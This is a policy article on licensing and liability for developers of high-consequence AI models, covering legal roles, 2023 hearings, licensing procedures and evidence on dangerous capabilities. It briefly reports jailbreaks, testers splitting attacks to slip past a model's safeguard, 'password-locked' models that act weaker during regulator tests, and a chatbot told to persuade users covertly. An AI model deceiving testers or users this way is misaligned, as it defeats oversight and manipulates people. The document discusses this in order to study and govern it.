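# Licensing the developers of high-consequence AI models, and their liability for downstream use

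## Background: who trains a model, who deploys it, and where the law can step in

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors are familiar examples. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability so far. A high-consequence model is a foundation model that can materially help someone do severe harm, for instance by synthesising a dangerous chemical, breaking into computer systems or manipulating opinion on a mass scale.

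Since 2023, lawmakers and researchers have debated two ways of governing the companies that train high-consequence AI models. One is licensing, which would make it unlawful to train, use or release a model without government permission. The other is liability, which would legally require the company that trained a model to pay for harm done after someone else has put it to use. Both are difficult because several parties may handle a model between its training and the harm.

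### From training to harm

The developer is the company that trains the model. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the many numbers that determine how it responds. This is the expensive step. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) put the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, put it at more than a hundred million. Running a finished model costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one.

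A downstream developer takes a model that someone else trained and modifies it, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data for a particular task). This can be very cheap. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on sample answers from one of OpenAI's models. As Anderljung and colleagues note, later research suggests that models made this way do not match the abilities of the larger model they imitate. The Stanford group took its model, Alpaca, offline over cost and safety concerns, but left the code and instructions for replicating it on a public site.

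The deployer uses a model or a product built on one, or offers it to users. A firm might connect a fine-tuned model to a search engine and a chemistry database and sell the result as a study aid. A model with tools can do things that it cannot do alone. The user is the last party in the chain. Suppose a customer of the study aid wants a toxic compound, words a request to get past the model's refusals (a "jailbreak"), and poisons a stranger with the compound. The stranger has no contract with anyone in the chain and may not know that a model was involved.

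The developer, the deployer and the user each knew different things, which affected how well each could have prevented the harm. The developer knew most about what the model could do, but nothing about this customer. Anderljung and colleagues observe that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development, since the same copywriting skill can produce a company's internal newsletter or propaganda. The deployer knew the product and its market, and only the user knew the purpose. One company can also hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI trains its own models, deploys them in ChatGPT and sells access to other firms, so for some harms it is both developer and deployer.

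The European Union's AI Act uses some of the same words differently. In the text reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. A firm that builds a product on another company's model is therefore a "downstream provider", a term listed in the table of the Act's definitions published by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The school that buys the study aid is the deployer. The poisoner at home is probably neither, because the definition of deployer excludes "personal non-professional activity". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) singles out the boundaries of this exclusion for careful reading.

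Under the Act, a party that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a working threshold of more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. A fine-tune on Alpaca's budget would fall far below that threshold for a frontier model. Yet Anderljung and colleagues list fine-tuning among the ways a model's capabilities can jump unexpectedly after release, so a modifier could in principle add a dangerous capability while staying well under the threshold. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

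### How a model leaves its developer

A model can have effects outside the company that developed it even if the company never releases it. Staff and hired testers may use the model internally, and the company may sell what it helps to produce. Anderljung and colleagues point out that internal use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. European law covers some internal use. In the European Commission's interpretation, a developer "places on the market" a model that it uses only internally if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union.

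The second channel is access through an interface. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests and receive answers through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. After release, the developer can still refuse requests, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, although jailbreaks show that this control has limits. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate that the company kept data from its API customers for thirty days solely to enforce its safety rules.

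Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how the model is used. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues still consider open release an important public good in general, because it makes capable models cheap and lets academics study them independently. For frontier models with potentially dangerous capabilities, they recommend withholding the weights until someone can show that release is safe.

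A model can also get out against its developer's wishes. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week, people had posted the files on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, making LLaMA an open-weight model in practice. Thieves can also take a model before any release, so a rule that applies only at release may come too late.

### Law before harm and law after it

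In the summer of 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died before inspectors recovered the last of it. *Certified Safe* recounts the case and traces the American drug law of 1938 to it. That law required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The agency at first had only sixty days to reject a drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended this to 180 days and also required trials of whether a drug works.

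Before 1938, the law dealt with a dangerous drug mostly after it had hurt someone. Afterwards, it also dealt with the drug before sale. A government has three main ways to act before harm occurs. It can require permission for an activity, set standards for how a company carries it out, and inspect. Anderljung and colleagues describe a licence as the "anticipatory, preventative" approach and note that it is common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. After harm occurs, the law works through damages, which a court orders the responsible party to pay to the victim, and penalties, which go to the state. The grounds for damages range from carelessness to liability without fault.

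Regulation and liability can both influence a company before its model causes harm. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety standard even if nobody has been hurt, and the prospect of a lawsuit can deter a company that expects to lose and has the money to pay. In practice, they differ in what they require. A licensing authority has to know beforehand what a dangerous model looks like and how to test for it. A court can wait to see what went wrong, but it needs a victim who can trace the injury to a defendant.

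AI models are harder to test than the drug comparison suggests. One ordinary toxicity test would have caught the poison in 1937. But a foundation model has so many possible uses that, as Anderljung and colleagues put it, exhaustive testing is nearly impossible, and users have kept finding new abilities and faults years after release.

### How the debate began in 2023

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 April 2023, Senator Joe Manchin asked what Congress could do about AI that it had failed to do about the internet. "I think we need a licensing regime," replied Jason Matheny, then chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. He was worried about theft and misuse of American technology, and wanted the regime to cover both the computation that goes into models and the finished models that companies were giving away. Developers of models above a certain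 size and capability would not be allowed to share them freely around the world, and would have to guarantee their security before deployment. Matheny did not favour a general halt to AI development, and thought a verifiable international pause close to impossible.

Altman made a better-known proposal four weeks later, on 16 May, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records that Altman, asked for two or three concrete reforms, proposed three. The first was a new regulator that would license any work above a set level of capability and could revoke those licences. The second was safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. The third was audits by independent experts. Altman intended the scheme for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical system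 with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than for the models of 2023.

The other witnesses disagreed about how to regulate AI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a review like the FDA's before any model reached a hundred million people, and an agency that could recall it afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, with no licence for the technology itself. Marcus and Altman both warned that a licence could impose burdens on small firms that large ones would easily bear.

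At the subcommittee's hearing, Senator Josh Hawley proposed liability as an alternative to licensing. He doubted the idea of an agency because, he said, American regulators usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and proposed a federal right of action, a statute that would let anyone harmed by the technology sue its maker. Gizmodo reported Altman's puzzled answer: "Can't people sue us?" Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that nobody knew which existing laws applied.

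*Frontier AI Regulation*, which appeared that July, gave licensing its first extended treatment in this debate. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper did not commit all of them to every claim. They based the case for regulation on three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a deployed model can fail, and models spread quickly. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They feared it would overburden developers if governments imposed it on the models of the day. They left the question of liability open. In a short summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion of the industry co-authors "healthy" and listed among the unsolved questions whether lawsuits should complement regulation or could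 sometimes replace it.

In September 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, proposed combining licensing and liability instead of treating them as alternatives. Their one-page framework, published by Blumenthal's office, called for an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework would also let injured people sue AI companies and clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from suits over what their users post, does not protect AI.

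The framework went further than Altman had, since it named a model already on sale. It required companies to "register" and mentioned conditions for a licence, but it did not specify the central point, which was what a company could not lawfully do without one. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal before Congress by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress did not enact the framework.

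Altman asked the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) remarked that this was far from his testimony two years earlier. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Transcript* that Altman and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach at the hearing.

The hearings and papers of 2023 left later lawmakers with two questions. The first is whether a company should need government permission before it trains, uses or releases a high-consequence model. The second is who should pay when someone uses such a model to do serious harm: the developer, the party that modified the model, the deployer or the user.

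## What a licence is, and which step it can control

A licence is a government permission without which an activity is unlawful. The government can attach conditions to it and can withdraw it. People also use the word for weaker arrangements, such as registration. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, writes that a licensing system would require developers "to register with a government body", which would then set rules for them. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework also mixed licensing with registration. Under a licence, unlike these weaker arrangements, a company that has filed everything the law requires must still wait for the government's permission, even if the government never replies.

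| Arrangement | What the law demands | If the government never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission before the activity starts | The activity stays unlawful |
| Registration | Notice to the government | The company goes ahead |
| Certification | A finding that a product meets a standard | The company must wait only if the law forbids sale without a certificate |
| Mandatory audit | A check by an outside auditor | The company goes ahead, and still owes the audit |
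| Power to block | Often notice or testing, but no permission | The company goes ahead until the government stops it |

A deadline can weaken a licence by letting a company go ahead when the regulator has not decided in time. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell any new drug that the FDA had not refused within sixty days. OpenAI proposed something similar for AI in June 2026, when it asked Congress to require a federal evaluation of frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the evaluator having enough staff to finish on time. Eight days later, Anthropic made a proposal that, as Khan describes it, would let the government block or reverse releases that fail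 its tests. This would be a licence only if developers also had to pass the tests before release.

*Certified Safe* argues that the distinction between a licence and a power to block releases matters little, because a regulator that can order a recall controls release anyway and is an approval regulator "in all but name". This is plausible if the regulator has enough staff to examine every release. If it doesn't, companies that need a licence have to wait, whereas under a power to block they can release models the regulator hasn't examined. A recall also doesn't work once a model's weights are public.

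Audit requirements can also be confused with licensing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Another draft, described in American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, would license the auditors but would not require developers to get government approval before deployment.

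### The steps a licence could control

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) divides government oversight into control of hardware, model creation and model dissemination. Dissemination needs to be divided further, because using a model internally, selling access to it and publishing its weights carry different risks.

The first step a licence can control is the operation of computing hardware. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require data centres and cloud providers operating above 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second to hold a licence, track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. This threshold is low, since a facility of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need more than three years to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which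 ControlAI would also require a licence for the training run.

Controlling hardware makes it harder to train a model in secret. *Certified Safe* notes that without such control, a developer could train half a model on one cloud company's computers and half on another's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on obeying the rules. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. But officials would grant a hardware licence before there was any model to test, so they could not examine what the model can do. The licence would also come too late for models that developers have already trained.

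A licence for the training run is the last one that can require security before there is a valuable model to steal. Smith gives the example of a computing cluster with poor security, from which a competing country steals a model as soon as it is trained. If only deployment needed a licence, regulators could ask how the developer had protected the model only after it was stolen. Belfield compares approval of training runs to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. However, officials would have to base their decision on a forecast, because the capabilities that worry them do not exist yet.

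Once training is over, a developer's staff can start using the model. A licence for internal use could prevent staff from misusing it or giving it access to systems where it could do damage, but such a licence would be hard to enforce. *Certified Safe* describes a firm that secretly copies a model after a supervised training run and gives the copy to its engineers, and recommends protecting whistleblowers who report such conduct. It cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent. Volkswagen had installed software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests in 11 million vehicles, and regulators learned of this in August 2015 from an employee who defied supervisors' instructions.

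A licence is easiest to base on good evidence when it controls customer access, because by then regulators have a finished model to test. Belfield suggests that they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further fine-tuning before they authorise release. Regulators could also end access by withdrawing the licence, since the developer still holds the weights. But a licence at this step comes too late to prevent theft during training or misuse by staff.

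Published weights can't be recalled, so any licence has to come before publication. A model bill drafted in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, shows how hard it would be to grant one. Its criteria for deploying a "high-concern" model include plans to trace the model, monitor it, shut it down and keep later modifications from making it more dangerous. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the bill, the blogger Zvi argues that no developer can do these things with published weights, so a serious reading of the criteria would make open release of such models illegal. The drafters avoided that conclusion by telling officials to weigh the benefits of open collaboration and to make no automatic determinations. An official who wanted to approve an open release would still have to explain why several of the bill's own criteria should not count.

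### Licensing a company, a model or an activity

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to license companies. A company licence suits requirements that stay the same from one model to the next, such as physical security, and withdrawing it can stop all of a company's covered work at once. But a company in good standing could release a dangerous model that no official had examined.

*Certified Safe* proposes licensing each model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new aircraft design. The licence would not cover products that other firms build on the model. Rules for licensing individual models have to specify how much fine-tuning turns a licensed model into a new one.

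The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill licenses activities, requiring separate permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment. Each permit covers particular hardware, a particular system or a particular set of users, and a substantial change requires a new application. Separate permits also allow different companies to carry out different steps. In Smith's example, Microsoft holds a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI applies for one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

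In practice, an activity licence can become a judgment of the company. Under the 2024 bill, officials would score each application partly on the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Zvi sees the case for this discretion, since a developer determined to game fixed rules could probably do so. But it would also let officials lock out newcomers or refuse a permit to someone the government disliked.

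### One application from start to finish

*Certified Safe* sets out a complete procedure, modelled mainly on the FAA's and run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The developer first talks informally with the agency and reports how much computation it plans to use. If the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the developer needs permission to train. (How to choose such thresholds is disputed.) The agency appoints a board of its own officials and independent machine-learning experts, which rules on each stage.

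The developer then files a Training Authorization Application, which has five parts:

- the design of the model, its training data and where the developer plans to deploy it;
- a timetable, with the exact amount of computation;
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at set points during training, with a margin of error;
- safety measures for the training itself;
- the security of every site that will hold the model.

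The predictions determine how much protection the developer must provide. A developer whose predictions are too high pays for security it does not need, and one whose predictions are too low risks a forced pause.

During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model at the agreed points and revises its predictions if the results fall outside the margin. The board can halt the run in extreme cases, for example if a model a third of the way through training already matches the best in the world and is still expected to improve substantially. This is a sensible answer to the forecasting problem, because the initial predictions can be wrong as long as the tests detect the error in time.

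Meanwhile the agency and the developer write two documents. The Certification Basis lists every requirement that the model must meet before release. The certification plan lists the tests that will show whether it does. The developer runs most of the tests, and must try to draw out the model's worst behaviour using any method people could use after release. The agency has full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and can add its own.

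When a requirement is too broad for any single test, the developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. For example, if the model must not materially help anyone make a toxic compound, the developer might claim both that the model refuses such requests even when users try to jailbreak it and that the monitoring system detects users who get past the refusals. Each claim would need its own test results.

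If the board doubts that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more evidence. If the model cannot meet the requirement, the developer can alter the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask to deploy it more narrowly. A model for a laboratory's trusted staff, for instance, might face fewer requirements on bias than a public chatbot. A successful applicant receives a Model Deployment Card, which lists the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal.

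The certificate does not need regular renewal. The developer must report incidents, keep testing the model as new techniques make it more powerful, and tell the agency before fine-tuning it to fix a safety problem. Inspectors visit, and the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The procedure has two serious weaknesses, both of which *Certified Safe* acknowledges. Nobody yet knows how to write a Certification Basis that covers every important danger. The agency also cannot easily be sure that the model it tests is the one the company deploys. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model, so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters the password.

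### Lighter treatment for low-risk uses

ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy both try to exempt harmless projects from the full licensing procedure. In addition to its licences for computing and training, ControlAI proposes an application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model. The maker of the chemistry study aid described earlier would have to declare its purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed and added no significant capability. For the most dangerous capabilities, ControlAI proposes prohibitions that no licence could lift. One would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, this would restrict much current practice, since AI is already accelerating AI development, according to the OpenAI blueprint that Khan analyses. A new board could also order the shutdown of dangerous models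 and applications.

The Center's 2024 bill would require registration at first and licensing as the risk grows. The developer of a "medium-concern" model would register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of the specified benchmarks, training would have to stop, because the model would count as high-concern and need permits. Panels of three randomly chosen officials would review applications within 60 days. Training a model after a refusal would be a felony, while using or improving one without ever applying would be only a misdemeanour. Zvi objects that this could reward developers for not applying.

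The bill has a fast-track form of less than two pages for low-risk systems, and it lists weather forecasting, fraud detection, self-driving cars and image generators as examples. Neil Chilson argued in Reason that the bill would regulate benign software such as weather models, and the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* replied that the bill explicitly exempts them. The form amounts to an exemption only if a forecaster may start work without waiting for a reply. Zvi objects that the list sorts systems by their purpose when the danger lies in what the underlying model can do, since a fraud detector could be built on a frontier model.

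The Center for AI Policy (2025) gave the exemption a firmer basis in a second bill, which excludes narrow systems and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Other developers would need an independent audit before a new federal office decided whether to grant them a deployment permit.

### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear power as models

AI licensing borrows from drug regulation the principle that a company must produce evidence before it may sell its product. American drug developers also need permission for each phase of clinical trials, so more people are put at risk only as the evidence grows. The FDA can judge that evidence against a century of records of which drugs harmed whom. No such record exists for AI, which also develops much faster. Clinical trials can take a decade, while *Certified Safe* reported one to two years between generations of frontier models.

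Aircraft regulation provides a model for detailed requirements. After take-off, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet upwards, and its emergency lights must work for ten minutes after a crash landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Regulators can write such rules because they know a lot about how aircraft fail. For commercial space launches, the FAA also limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001, but no one can calculate a comparable figure for a language model. Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a company's own evidence. Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

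The nuclear comparison is strongest at the hardware stage. Operators of nuclear plants have to submit safety cases, and governments control the supply of materials and equipment. Belfield argues that AI hardware should be easier to control, since each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield adds that the case weakens if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to get the same results with much less computation. It also weakens once training is finished, because a model's weights are in effect a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. American nuclear law does have a tool for that kind of problem, since the Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosure of "Restricted Data" about nuclear weapons, as Bullock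 and colleagues note. Mark and Scher (2025) also treat the Act as an administrative precedent.

In all three industries, the regulator has the advantage of knowing what the product is for. A reactor generates power and an airliner carries passengers. A drug can have unexpected effects, but doctors prescribe it for a limited range of conditions. A language model has no limited purpose, and other firms will connect it to tools that did not exist when the regulator tested it. A licence can restrict a model to one company's staff or to a single product, so that the tests can concentrate on that setting. If a chatbot is open to the public, the regulator has to approve it without knowing what uses customers will later invent.

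## Which models count as high-consequence

A law on high-consequence models has to specify how much help with severe harm is too much. Researchers use "uplift" to mean what a model adds to what people could already do with textbooks, search engines and hired experts. The evidence of uplift is strong for cyber intrusion and thin for chemistry. Large experiments have studied the manipulation of opinion, but their results depend heavily on how people come to talk to the model.

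### Drugs and toxic chemicals

Anderljung and colleagues cite two early experiments. In one, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000, including some known chemical weapons. In the other, researchers gave a language model access to the internet and an automated laboratory, and reported that it sometimes planned and carried out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Neither experiment measured how much more a person could do with such a system than without it.

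The most detailed recent evidence is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, which applies two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic admits it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, but treats it as having done so. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2.

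For chemistry, this judgment rests on very few people. Specialists worked through weapons scenarios with a version of the model that Anthropic had trained without its usual refusals, and rated the uplift from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found using the model comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A third rated the uplift 0, meaning the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. All of the automated weapons tests concerned biology.

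Reviewers also found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. The errors are some reason to doubt the CB-1 finding, since that threshold concerns the people least able to spot them. However, in a biology exercise that asked teams to protect a crop from an engineered disease, seven of the nine participants thought they could not have finished without the model, though this was their own estimate and the task was defensive.

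Anthropic was already less confident in June, when it called its finding that Mythos 5 fell below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By July the company was also treating Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, as having CB-1 abilities. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 finding, urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

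Both thresholds cover only catastrophes, so they exclude the poisoner who used a chemistry study aid to kill one stranger and someone making illegal drugs in a kitchen. A legislature that copied Anthropic's definitions would leave these cases out. If it wanted to include them, it would have even less evidence about how much models add to what such people can already do.

### Cyber intrusion

Computer attacks are easier to study because researchers can build a target and see whether a model breaks in. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to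 capture, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

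An exploit is a working attack on a flaw in software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview's skill at developing them a "step-change" and one of the main reasons Anthropic withheld the model from general release. Later models improved further. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, the model built a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that confines an attacker who gets in, so the success rate against ordinary users would be lower.

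These abilities soon reach cheaper or more widely available models. In the results accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, between Mythos 5.1 (61.7%) and Mythos 5.2 (76.3%).

Legislators would also have to decide whether to classify models by their weights or by the product offered to users. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted organisations and Fable to the public. On most interfaces, Fable passes suspicious requests to an older model, so its cyber performance is close to that model's. Outside testers tried to get around this safeguard by splitting attacks into innocent-looking requests. Four sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a weaker second model. Classifying by weights would mean treating Mythos and Fable alike,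 as the American government did when it briefly restricted exports of both in June 2026. Legislators could treat them differently if they classified by product, but they would have to assume that nobody steals the weights.

### Manipulation of opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to discuss it with an AI model or a person. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money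 for Save the Children as the canvassers did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

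*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive. However, all the participants had agreed to have a political conversation, which few chatbot users ever ask for.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose the subject. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for a month, and then instructed it to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero on that measure, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved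 it by 21 points. Four in ten of those assigned to the covert treatment never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics, and those who did changed their minds only slightly. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Manipulation is the hardest of the three dangers to define in law, because changing someone's mind is normally lawful and often good. A statute on chemicals or hacking can start from an act that is already a crime, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into someone's computer. Even so, it is hard to draw the line on hacking, since defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic's compromise for Fable 5.1 is to allow the search in source code, which defenders usually have, and to block it in finished programs, which attackers more often work from.

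A definition based on persuasive strength would cover every leading model, including one used to raise money for a children's charity. A definition based on falsehood would miss manipulation by selective truth, and would depend on what a deployer told the model to argue. Velez and colleagues found covert persuasion weaker than open persuasion, so a definition based on secrecy would miss the stronger form, though it looks more promising as a legal test. The harm also depends on how many people a campaign reaches, which depends on the deployer. American free-speech law is another obstacle. Regulating what deployers do would be easier than making persuasiveness a reason to license training. For example, Velez and colleagues think outside audits of chatbots' answers could expose hidden persuasion.

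### Training compute, with a worked example

A statute can pick out models by the computation used in training, by their performance in tests or by the size of the company that makes them. Computation has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts. The usual estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), and then by six. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects it. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

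6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

ControlAI would require a training licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. *Certified Safe* proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is twelve times the first threshold and just over the second.

A developer could get back under the higher threshold by cutting the training data to 16.6 trillion tokens, which brings the total to 9.96 × 10²⁵. The total also depends on the model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total without that cut would be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

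Falling computing prices bring more and more models over a fixed threshold, so the drafters of SB 1047 also required the computation to cost at least $100 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run in the example would take about 83 million chip-hours and cost $167 million. At $1 an hour, it would cost $83 million, and the bill would not cover an equally capable model.

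A small firm might train a specialised chemistry model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a sixteen-thousandth of the lower threshold. The firm would also fall outside the company-size trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They illustrate it with a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development.

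The table also includes two cases in which a small firm starts from the large model. In the first, the firm fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of chemistry. In the second, the firm uses distillation, training a smaller model on the large model's answers. The smaller model has 30 billion parameters and is trained on two trillion tokens.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? | Developer over $1 billion a year? |
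|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model from a large company | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small firm's fine-tuned version | 6 × 10²¹ added | Only if the original run counts | Only if the original run counts | No |
| Small firm's distilled model | 3.6 × 10²³ | No | No | No |
| Small firm's chemistry model | 6 × 10²⁰ | No | No | No |

None of these figures shows whether the chemistry model is dangerous, but the drug-discovery experiment suggests that a narrow system can be. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems out of their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted laws would be a better way to regulate them. The harm from a model built to find toxic compounds, they reasoned, is intended or at least foreseeable. Excluding these systems is reasonable as long as the targeted laws are passed.

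Distillation is harder to set aside, because the resulting model can be as general as the original. Developers try to prevent it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirects certain distillation requests to a weaker model. A legislature could count the computation that produced the larger model's answers toward the resulting model's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this question, and also ask whether failed runs count and what happens when a model keeps learning after release. States could answer differently, so a model might need a licence in one state but not in another. Outsiders often cannot check the total. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count or training data of Mythos 5.

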